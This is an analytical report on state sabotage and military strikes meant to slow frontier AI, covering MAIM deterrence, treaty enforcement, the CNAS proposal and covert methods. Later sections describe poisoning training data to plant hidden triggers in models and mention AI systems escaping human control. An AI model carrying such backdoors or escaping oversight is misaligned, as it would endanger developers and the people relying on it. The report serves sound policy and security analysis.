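# Military and covert state operations to slow AI development: feasibility, law and likelihood

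## What counts as an operation to slow AI development

A few companies with very large computing resources build frontier AI, the most capable artificial intelligence at a given time. Several of them are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human performance across a wide range of tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed it at nearly all tasks. Some security analysts expect that a government that feared such a system in foreign hands would sabotage or bomb the project before it finished. A few recommend that governments prepare to do so. The idea draws on past attacks on nuclear programmes, but AI requires different inputs, most of them held by companies. What an attack could achieve depends on those inputs.

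### What frontier AI depends on

Training a frontier model takes compute from many thousands of specialised chips running together, and very few firms can make these chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the supply chain in 2025. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants run the process that most AI chips need. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the market for the specialised memory that AI chips use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge as a caveat that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

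The chips go into data centres. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that American sites were reaching gigawatt scale, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion that year. New sites are often delayed by a lack of electricity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled data-centre finances and found that the wait for power matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. In its model, a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. This financial loss does not translate directly into lost progress in AI.

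Frontier AI research depends on fewer people than its budgets suggest. Scher and colleagues estimate from the contributor lists of six published models that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, and guess that only hundreds are critical to frontier work. The Hoover Institution (2026) also puts the number of elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds. The size of this workforce may matter less as AI systems take over more of the research.

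Algorithms, the methods developers use to turn compute into a capable model, improve quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, or nine over two years. A developer left with one-ninth of its chips could then, after two years, train a model that had once needed all of them, if research kept its pace, which is doubtful with so few chips left for experiments. A single invention can bring a larger gain than a typical year of progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation about sevenfold.

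An attacker can damage chip plants, data centres and power supplies, which are expensive and slow to replace. It can also harm researchers or frighten them away, but it cannot erase knowledge of a method that has already spread to other people. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an essay built on a quantitative model of attacks on compute, lists this among the main limits on what force can achieve, along with how quickly new chips replace lost ones.

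### Defining a slowing operation

No settled term covers both sabotage and open attack. This report uses "slowing operation" to mean a covert or military act by a state to delay or stop AI development. Sabotage is covert damage to a project, by cyber or physical means, that the state responsible does not acknowledge. A strike is an open attack with physical weapons.

The actor has to be a state. An extremist who sets fire to a data centre may want the same delay, but the police and criminal courts can deal with that, and there is no question of it starting a war. If a government directs the arsonist, the act counts as the government's own.

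Theft is harder to place, because spies and saboteurs may enter a company by the same route. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals don't attempt to dominate AI because each expects the others to sabotage the attempt. Its example of an escalation ladder puts spying on developers' messages and devices below covert sabotage, but puts the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, above it. That order makes sense as a guess about how angry the victim would be, but it makes little sense as a ranking by delay, because the victim still has the weights and can carry on, while the thief speeds up. Espionage that only steals therefore falls outside the definition. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank,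 also separates theft from delay. It recommends preparing to steal Chinese AGI technology and, in a separate recommendation, studying how to stop China from developing it.

Export controls are the opposite case. A state imposes them, often partly to cause delay, but it acts openly and without force by forbidding its companies to sell. Chan told Congress that they limit the compute of Chinese laboratories, although a shortage of capital does too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that employs Scher and colleagues, wants a halt to frontier AI. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) puts export controls on the same scale as sabotage, ending by asking why no threats or sabotage "beyond export controls" were yet visible. Sabotage that works as intended may never become visible, so this is weak evidence that none took place. A single scale is a fair way to think about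 pressure on a rival, but it is too coarse for law and escalation, because destroying a rival's chips is likely to provoke a very different response than refusing to sell them.

Regulation falls outside the definition for the same reason. IFP, another Washington think tank, has examined proposals to "pace" AI through domestic policy and found the word vague enough to cover many measures. All of these measures rely on a government's authority over its own territory.

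A wartime attack on a data centre is not a slowing operation if the attacker's aim is to cripple the enemy's logistics, because the attacker wants an immediate effect rather than slower AI development. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls data centres increasingly lucrative targets for sabotage and kinetic warfare because they run systems on which government, banking, transport and health care depend, a reason unrelated to superintelligence. Several data centres came under attack in the wars of 2026, and counting those attacks as slowing operations would make such operations look far more common than the evidence supports.

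The definition's weak point is that it depends on purpose, which governments conceal or misstate. The target and timing of an attack give some indication of its purpose, but many data centres both train new models and serve customers, so an attack on one may not have been meant to slow AI development.

### Three purposes

Writers on the subject have proposed three reasons for a state to act, and they lead to different targets and different ideas of success.

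Most of the security literature starts from the fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other state could resist it militarily. Hendrycks and colleagues compare sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors' position against the Aztecs. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that great powers facing such a threat "have sometimes lashed out in preventive wars". A state with this motive cares about the gap between itself and the leader, so it has no reason to stop its own project and would consider a delay that lets it catch up a success.

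Loss of control is a different fear. An AI system could escape human direction and endanger everyone, whichever country built it. On this view, an ally's laboratory is as dangerous as an enemy's, and a state that wrecked a foreign project and then raced ahead with its own would gain nothing unless it was much more careful than the other state. Hendrycks and colleagues cite both fears and treat them as cumulative, since a rival's success and a rival's accident each threaten survival. But the two fears can lead to different decisions. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on an exercise in which participants debated how the United States should respond to the approach of AGI. Those who gave more weight to falling behind China than to threats to humanity were the ones who recommended action against China's progress. A discussion among invited participants is weak evidence of what a cabinet would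 do, but it suggests that officials who agree on the facts may still disagree about whom to stop.

The remaining purpose is to enforce an international ban. The fullest proposal is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used in 2025. It would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 top-end Nvidia chips of that period (about $500,000 worth) outside monitored sites. Article XII authorises "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military action to destroy AI hardware, where credible evidence shows that a state or other actor is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to.

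The draft sets conditions on this power. Except in emergencies, states must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publish what it is targeting and when it will stop, and may not use the operation to take territory or change a regime. The treaty's executive council reviews the operation afterwards. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

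The promise is the main novelty, but it binds only the treaty's parties, while Article XII also covers states that never joined or have withdrawn, which are the most likely targets. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, so no government can currently cite enforcement of a ban as its purpose. A government could still act out of fear of a rival, since that purpose does not depend on a treaty.

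### Hard cases

If China blockaded Taiwan and the supply of advanced chips stopped, whether the blockade counted as an operation to slow AI development would depend on China's motive. It would count if China acted when it did because it feared an American superintelligence, but not if it aimed to force Taiwan to submit and the loss of chips was a side effect. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* warns that such a blockade could backfire, because the shock could lead Washington to give most of the country's existing compute to its leading laboratory, leaving that laboratory with more than it would otherwise have had. Motives would probably be mixed, so a workable test is whether the government would have acted at that time and in that way without the AI motive. Outsiders might be unable to apply this test until the government opened its archives, perhaps decades later.

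A strike on a university computing centre during a war seems easier to classify. It is not a slowing operation unless evidence shows that AI development was the reason. University machines are usually tiny compared with the sites Chan describes, so destroying one would barely delay frontier AI, and the attacker was more likely targeting weapons research or mistaken about the building. The draft treaty could change this classification, because its 16-chip limit would mean that an ordinary university cluster needed monitoring, and one that a non-member used for forbidden research could become a target.

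A government that openly uses its legal powers to close a laboratory in its own country is regulating AI development, even if its aim is delay and armed police carry out the closure. Such closures are still relevant, because a government that can order one has much less reason to consider force, and because a rival might demand one in exchange for not attacking. A government that secretly corrupted a domestic company's training runs would technically meet the definition, but the proposals in the literature concern projects outside the attacking state's legal jurisdiction.

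### From one magazine article to a policy literature

The idea of using military force to slow AI development reached a wide audience on 29 March 2023, when TIME published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought it asked for too little. He expected superhuman AI built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, so he wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also wanted a limit on compute that would fall over time, and tracking of every chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster anyway, he wrote, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

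The reaction focused on the article's statement that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war. Vice, for example, published *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Yudkowsky replied in two notes. On 30 March he distinguished lawful force, which stands behind every law and treaty, from private violence, which he rejected. On 31 March he denied proposing nuclear first use. He said the treaty's members should strike with conventional weapons even if the target state threatened nuclear retaliation, and should announce this well in advance, because unclear commitments had helped to start both world wars. He conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories and that threatening an outsider is extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

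*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, described a similar threat. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. It dismissed a voluntary moratorium as unenforceable and argued that states would sabotage dangerous projects out of self-interest, without a treaty requiring it. This moved the discussion from the ethics of a ban to strategy. A month later, MIRI published an essay comparing the two proposals. MIRI agreed that states would act, but doubted that they could recognise the dangerous moment in time, and preferred to set the limit much earlier, at advanced chip-making or the concentration of chips in data centres. In May, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) included "Threat of Sabotage" as one of four scenarios for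 the world's response to AI, alongside an agreed halt, an American national project and light regulation. It rated the scenario's risk of war as high and its stability as ambiguous. The draft treaty followed in November and expanded Yudkowsky's one sentence about an airstrike into a nine-paragraph article.

Scholars of international security took up the question in the same period. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with RAND, asked whether the greater danger lay in the ambiguous years before AGI or in the race itself. A separate RAND paper considered preventive attack directly. The newsletter Import AI concluded from that paper that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI, so explaining the technology to leaders may raise the risk of war.

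By 2026 the disagreement was over policy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argued that the United States should make itself resilient to whatever AI brings, and expressly declined to recommend restricting the pace of AI development. In August, CNAS advised Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) presented this advice as a call to prepare for bombing.

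## Why a state might attack, and whether it would know when

The best-known argument that governments will attack one another's AI projects comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the first state to have superintelligence would gain decisive power over all others, and that its rivals would foresee this. They also argue that sabotaging the project would be easier than protecting it, so rivals would sabotage it or threaten to, and a leading state that understood this would hold back.

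Oscar Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* identifies two conclusions in this argument. The first is a prediction that if the United States leads, Chinese sabotage or the threat of it will keep Washington from building superintelligence alone. The second is a recommendation that people try to stabilize an arrangement in which the two countries advance slowly together under that threat, because this is the safest likely path. Someone could accept the prediction but reject the recommendation, for example if they expect attacks and want to prevent them. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Delaney, criticizes the original paper for blurring the two conclusions and tests only the prediction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to them and several other critics.

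Most of these writers cast the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The same logic would apply to any pair of rivals. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because Russia has no other way to compete in AI.

### Decisive power for the first owner

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and that this speed would matter more than any particular weapon. They expect such a lead to open during an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with almost no human involvement, unlike the AI-assisted research that companies already do. As evidence that the industry takes the idea seriously, they quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be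 parlayed into a durable advantage".

Nuclear weapons are the strongest objection to this claim. Delaney points out that a government can protect its nuclear command systems from cyberattack by disconnecting them from outside networks. More speculative methods, such as using swarms of miniature drones to jam missile launchers, would probably miss some. If dozens of warheads survived, the leading state could win a war and still lose several cities. Delaney therefore distinguishes a decisive advantage, which lets a state prevail, from an overwhelming one, which lets it prevail with negligible harm to itself. Only an overwhelming advantage would make it safe to attack a nuclear power at will.

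CNAS suggests that a government may sometimes be unable to turn the capabilities of AGI, the less powerful technology, into power. It would have to apply AGI to specific tasks and get better value from it than from other methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, and mention advanced missile defence, but they don't show how a state would do this. Their stronger argument is that governments "cannot base their national security on the hope" that AI companies are wrong about automated research. A rival might then attack without being certain that it would be dominated, if it feared domination enough. But a government that puts the chance of domination at one in ten may well be more afraid of a nuclear war.

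A state might also attack because it fears that humans will lose control of AI, and this fear doesn't depend on anyone gaining a lead. Delaney notes that for China, an American system that escaped human control would be no better than American supremacy.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Wildeford and Delaney's main evidence against a decisive lead was that none had appeared. In 2025 they put China about six months behind and described progress as coming at a digestible pace. The gap still appeared small in 2026, when a Chinese article on the CNAS report, 中华网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), relayed an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States led China in advanced models by "months". That estimate is too vague to show whether China has been catching up, but it suggests the leading American companies had not pulled away since 2025.

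This is fair evidence that no state yet had a decisive lead in models, but much weaker evidence that none will get one. A company may hold back stronger models than the ones outsiders can compare. More importantly, a lead of a few months would matter more if research sped up. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, imagining a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. A developer that started three months before its rival would complete two and a half years' worth of research at the old pace before the rival began, or thirty years' worth at the faster of Altman's two rates. Nobody knows whether research can accelerate this much, since experiments need chips and time as well as ideas. The present gap does not show how large a lead would become if it did.

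Theft could keep the gap small even then. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model's weights if it wanted to, given security at the time they wrote. Delaney later added that, with fewer chips, China might fall behind even while running the same models, because it could run fewer copies of them.

The small gap between the United States and China probably makes a Chinese attack less likely in the near term, because a government that expects to copy each advance within months has little reason to risk a war over one. That gap would not reassure Russia, however. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states with weak AI programmes might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' best models.

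### Whether rivals would understand the danger

A government won't fight over superintelligence unless it believes it is a real prospect. Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis of MIRI doubt that powerful states will have that foresight. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little justification to spy on foreign AI developers, and that military cyber commands routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. They say many American security analysts already understand the stakes, and that it would be unwise to assume Chinese analysts don't.

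That reply is more convincing about whether a state could prepare an attack than about whether it would decide to launch one. An intelligence agency can collect the right facts and have plans ready while the country's leaders remain unconvinced. Delaney thinks it is much harder to forecast the effects of an unprecedented technology than to track its development by espionage. Delaney also reports that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will scale to superintelligence. If those doubters are wrong, China may be working on other designs when the American breakthrough comes.

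Specialists disagree about how seriously Beijing takes AGI. CNAS considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is a "messy and still-developing mix" of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding aim of Chinese AI developers as it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute that follows China, describes AGI as a critical objective of state technology planning, and traces this to a 2017 government plan whose definition of new-generation AI includes mathematical models and theory for "data-driven general artificial intelligence". CNAS's reading seems safer, because a phrase about research in a 2017 plan is weak evidence of what leaders would risk a war over.

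Even a government that believed in the danger would have to break with current norms to attack. Wildeford and Delaney write that states regard AI training as legitimate and missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. This is true, but the nuclear norm changed after governments had seen the weapons used. The norm against attacking data centres would have to change before anyone had seen superintelligence, because after that sabotage would come too late to matter.

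### The cost of sabotage and the cost of defence

The claim that attack is cheaper than defence rests mainly on the physical infrastructure that frontier AI needs. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax". A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but it would have to take the money and time from its research.

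Wildeford and Delaney question whether an attack would be worth the effort. Cyberattacks may not stop a project, owners can rebuild data centres, and a company can move a training run elsewhere. Developers may also learn to spread training across many sites, or build in hardened or hidden places. If so, the leader could deter an attack by making it unlikely to work.

Hendrycks and Khoja limit their claim to the near term, which makes it easier to defend. They give no figures for either cost. Delaney, reviewing the exchange, largely agrees with them about the present, because compute is very centralised and even a successful effort to protect it might take long enough for the rival to catch up. Delaney also suggests a form of sabotage that may require no damage. China could plant hidden malicious behaviour in an American model during training, or merely claim that it had. If the American military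 could not rule this out, it might not trust the model for the uses that would give it an advantage.

So the attacker probably has the cost advantage for now, at least if the aim is disruption. Estimates vary a good deal on whether disruption would produce a useful delay.

### Whether the threat would stop anyone

A threat works only if its target is better off complying than defying it. RAND's commentary on the strategy, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), argued that the threat of sabotage fails this test. A state loses its programme whether it gives in or carries on and is attacked, so it might as well carry on.

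Let V be the value of success to the leader, p the chance that sabotage stops the project, and C the other losses from defiance, such as wrecked equipment or a wider conflict. The leader gets nothing if it stops and can expect (1 − p)V − C if it continues, so it will continue unless C is greater than (1 − p)V. When success would bring world dominance, V is so large that the threat of sabotage will make the leader stop only if sabotage is almost certain to work or would bring very large losses of other kinds.

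Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rival states need not demand a complete stop. They could threaten to attack only if the leader used especially dangerous methods, above all the intelligence recursion, which would steer it towards slower ones. In the terms above, compliance would then be worth something to the leader, perhaps a great deal, so a less certain threat would be enough. They also argue that a determined leader would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down even without an attack. If it refused all negotiation while fortifying its sites, other states would have clear evidence of its intentions.

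This is a fair answer to the RAND objection, but it depends more on the attacker's ability to tell one research method from another. An attacker that permits ordinary development but forbids a recursion needs to know what happens inside the laboratory, while one that demands a complete halt needs to know only whether a project exists.

Wildeford and Delaney argue that fear of retaliation could deter the saboteur as easily as fear of sabotage deters the state leading in AI. Delaney's review also mentions China's long history of "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might treat a real one as a bluff. Starting with minor sabotage and escalating gradually could show that the threat was serious.

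### What a rival can observe

Building partly on the RAND commentary, Wildeford and Delaney compared the proposal with nuclear deterrence and identified seven conditions that make deterrence work. Each side can recognise a nuclear attack, see it coming and know who launched it. Its own weapons would survive to strike back and would almost certainly reach their targets. The weapons do not launch themselves, and everyone understands all of this in advance. They judged that most of these conditions were missing or doubtful for AI.

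Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison with nuclear deterrence unhelpful, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it finishes. It therefore doesn't matter whether the saboteur could survive a first strike or whether the victim could identify it, so some of the seven conditions don't apply. Visibility matters more, though, because a state trying to stop a superintelligence in time has to act on an estimate of how close the project is, whereas a state that has suffered a nuclear attack knows it has been attacked.

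A state considering an attack can easily find out some of what it needs to know. A site that draws a gigawatt of power is hard to hide, and the few firms that make advanced chips are under constant scrutiny. Analysts can use the number of chips and the time they run to estimate how large a training run a developer could attempt. CNAS recommends that Washington build a technically sophisticated system for tracking such inputs, along with thresholds for the performance of frontier models.

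Better algorithms leave no such trace. A developer that finds a more efficient method can train a stronger model in the same building with the same electricity. After an advance as large as the transformer, an observer who had counted every chip correctly could underestimate the developer's capacity sevenfold. Hardware also reveals little about how it is used, since a data centre full of AI systems doing research may look from outside much like one where they answer customers' questions.

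Unreleased models are also hard to track. Outsiders can test a public model within hours, but a company may use a stronger one internally for months. A rival would care most about the model that is speeding up research inside the laboratory, and a foreign government needs spies, intercepted messages or stolen files to learn about it. Delaney expects China to manage this, because American companies' security probably won't be good enough to keep it out. The United States may be worse placed to watch China. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, has said that it has been decades since the American government organised itself to steal technological secrets.

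Even a state with good access would have to interpret what it learned. In the RAND exercise with invited participants, the players had to decide whether technical claims about AI were true. Some were implied by the timetable of a Chinese crash programme. Others came from an American company that had a reason to exaggerate because it was asking for government support. A real cabinet would get much of its expert advice from companies in the same position. Wildeford and Delaney add that even a government that could see a rival's system might struggle to judge how dangerous it was as a weapon.

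Hendrycks and Khoja report Abecassis's objection that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond, but they say most projections give months to years. Delaney argues that sabotage makes sense only if progress is slow enough for China to react in time, but fast enough that the United States could get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. Delaney thinks a range of months to years is plausible and would probably leave enough time, though a sudden algorithmic breakthrough could still catch China by surprise.

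A government with poor information can also attack too soon. Rehman and colleagues warned about premature sabotage based on bad intelligence. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, made a related point about sudden jumps in capability. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers, but attribute them to the race for superintelligence rather than to their proposal, which includes transparency measures meant to reduce them. They are right that governments would have incomplete information even without the proposal. But a government that has adopted a policy of sabotage, prepared the means and told its rivals is more likely to act on a mistaken report than one that has done none of this. The proposal's net effect on safety depends on how much transparency the rivals allow each other, and they have agreed on very little so far. CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders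 discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

### Red lines and small steps

Even a rival that could see everything would have to decide which development justified an attack. A model does not become a superintelligence at a single moment, and Delaney stresses that the threat to China comes from the size of the gap, which can grow gradually.

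Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line. If a huge fleet of AI systems is autonomously engineering the next generation, they write, "disruption would clearly be warranted". They agree that "AGI" would be too vague to serve as one. But automation also comes in degrees, and Delaney calls even this line "quite fuzzy and continuous". A laboratory might let AI systems write its code, then choose its experiments, then interpret the results, while fewer and fewer people approved the decisions.

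The state leading in AI could exploit uncertainty about what would trigger an attack. It could expand its training runs and data centres in steps too small to give its rival a clear occasion to act, a tactic Wildeford and Delaney call salami slicing. Each step that goes unanswered would make the rival's threat to attack less believable to the leader. This could also happen unintentionally, since companies competing for customers would expand in much the same way.

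Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need precise red lines. They note that American generals have indicated they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. They also point out that much of the law works despite undefined words such as "reasonable". Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has specified exactly what would lead NATO to shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

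These examples show that an uncertain response can deter, but in each of them the offending act is visible. Radar picks up the aircraft, everyone notices a blackout, and a court establishes what happened before it decides whether the conduct was reasonable. With AI, both the act and the response would be uncertain. A leader in AI development that thinks it can cross the line unseen has less to fear from not knowing where the line is.

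The example of American cyber policy also poses a problem for advocates of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 version as a reason China might not dare to attack an American AI project at all. If vague threats protect infrastructure from cyberattack, they may protect data centres too.

The attacker could also move in small steps, starting with minor sabotage to warn the leader that it was nearing a red line and doing more if the leader kept going. Hendrycks and Khoja regard such early moves as a last resort for communicating when talks have failed, and Delaney thinks they would leave time to negotiate. But the leader could easily miss or misread the warning. A company whose training run fails may blame its own engineers, and a saboteur that wants to stay hidden can hardly explain what it meant. To send a clear signal, it would have to give up some of the deniability that makes sabotage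 less risky than an open strike.

Outsiders could more easily see a breach of the earlier limit that MIRI prefers, on chip-making or large data centres. But many of the breaches they saw would be by companies that were only serving customers, and few governments would risk a war over an ordinary commercial building. The recursion is much closer to the danger than these limits are, but it is hard to observe. Inspections might reduce this problem. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted visits to data centres and systems that verify where chips are, but they argue that states will not accept such measures without some pressure.

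### Whether to make the threat stable

The recommendation in *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that states will be inclined to sabotage AI projects anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on a ladder of increasingly severe responses, discuss red lines, verify each other's conduct and avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that would look like a drastic escalation. They see this as a route to cooperation, since a treaty to limit AI would need a way to detect and stop violations.

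Delaney describes what an American government would do if it agreed. It would build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It would not adopt the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening and would have less need to use missiles. It would also try to make China more worried about superintelligence. A government that preferred to race would do roughly the opposite. It would harden its sites, spread out its training, threaten severe retaliation and try to persuade China that it had no plans for domination.

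Deliberately weak security is the hardest of these measures to accept. The original strategy also aims to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and a laboratory that Chinese intelligence can enter is easier for others to enter too. An American president would have trouble explaining why the country's most valuable technology should remain open to sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney expect opponents to call any such concession weakness or blackmail.

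Delaney doesn't choose between the two policies, because the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how acceptable it would be to share the future with China. Someone who thinks the safety problem is nearly hopeless without a long pause may accept some strikes to get one. Delaney recommends research on verification and AI safety under either policy.

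Two of the three RAND commentators have since looked for ways to make attacks less tempting. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Karl Mueller and Frelinger propose a "rideout" strategy, arguing that belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives an all-out race. A country that can absorb a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack, and one whose own AI industry can survive damage is a less attractive target. A government can begin their approach alone, which is a practical advantage. But the approach depends on resilience, which may not be possible if superintelligence is as powerful as Hendrycks and Khoja fear.

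### The CNAS proposal and the Chinese reaction

In *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, Stokes reversed the usual roles by considering what the United States might do if China were about to win. Stokes is deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific programme and a former national security official in the Obama administration. The report assumes, rather than forecasts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines the choices that would follow.

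The report's summary recommends the exercise on intervention and does not mention bombing, but the more detailed proposals do. According to 中华网, Stokes lists diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options, including strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before China has completed it. Wilkins quotes a passage on how a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and Stokes's view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, however, quotes Stokes as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

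Some of the coverage presented this as a call to attack. Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributed the words of that headline to a "Former Obama Admin Official". Stokes had asked the government to study whether and when an attack might be justified, and said at an online event on 3 September that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify one. Such planning would still be a significant step, because identifying targets and gathering intelligence on them makes a strike easier to order later.

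Stokes's own analysis gives reasons for caution. If AGI does not automatically bring dominance, the United States could live with a Chinese lead more easily and would have a weaker case for risking war. Stokes also warns that the stages on the way to AGI might be hard to tell apart if its emergence is neither distinct nor observable. An American president then could not be sure whether a strike would be in time, too late or unnecessary. The case for planning is that China might achieve a surprise breakthrough, perhaps in robotics, and a government forced to decide quickly would do better with some preparation.

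The Chinese article, headlined (roughly translated) "'Utterly reckless': US think tank proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres", is a commentary from the nationalist news site Guancha rather than an official statement. The word "reckless" comes from an American, William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, who warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. The commentary accepts that a think-tank report is not government policy, but argues that open discussion of such strikes poisons the atmosphere. It calls AGI a technological hypothesis that has yet to materialise, describes the data centres as civilian infrastructure, and says that technological competition is no reason for war.

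One commentary is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders think, though its tone fits Delaney's observation that many influential people in China are sceptical about superintelligence. Nothing in it indicates that Beijing might consider doing the same to American data centres. Publicity of this kind could change Chinese thinking on both points. A Chinese official who had never worried about AGI would learn from the report that a prominent American analyst considers it important enough to plan a war over, and might decide to protect China's data centres better or look more closely at America's.

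## What covert sabotage and cyberattacks could achieve

*Superintelligence Strategy* places covert sabotage below open attack on its escalation ladder, on the assumption that sabotage is less likely to start a war. There is very little public evidence about sabotage of AI projects, so estimates of its effect rely on forecasts, studies of laboratory security and the record of attacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

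### Kinds of covert action

A saboteur could make a training run fail or produce a worse model. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so after an obvious failure they can return to the last good copy and lose only the work done since. A subtle fault sets them back further because they don't know when it began. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about a US-China AI race, Dean (2025) expects saboteurs to put secrecy first for this reason. A lasting bug could delay the other side for weeks or months.

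A state could also corrupt training data, since developers collect much of it from sources that outsiders can write to. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, mentions American studies in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. A trigger makes a model misbehave only in particular circumstances, so it would not slow development by itself. But developers have no reliable way to rule one out. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting laboratories against the most capable states, call detecting malicious data an open research problem. They would have developers isolate all outside data until software and human reviewers had checked it, which takes time even if no one attacks.

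A data centre that loses its electricity or cooling stops at once, but the length of the delay depends on what the attacker breaks. After a blackout and explosion at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in April 2021, the nuclear analyst David Albright told The Intercept (2021) that the saboteurs probably meant to destroy centrifuges rather than just cut the power, which is easy to restore. Specialised data-centre equipment can be much harder to replace. Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, reported in 2025 that many critical parts come mostly or only from China, and that some are on back order for years. According to TIME's account of their work (Perrigo, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*), they describe an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could shut a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. They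 also heard of a real attack on a component. If it had succeeded, it would have shut down a top American company's site for months. The Harrises withheld the $20,000 method, so outsiders can't check the figure. The estimate also covers only one site, and a large developer has others.

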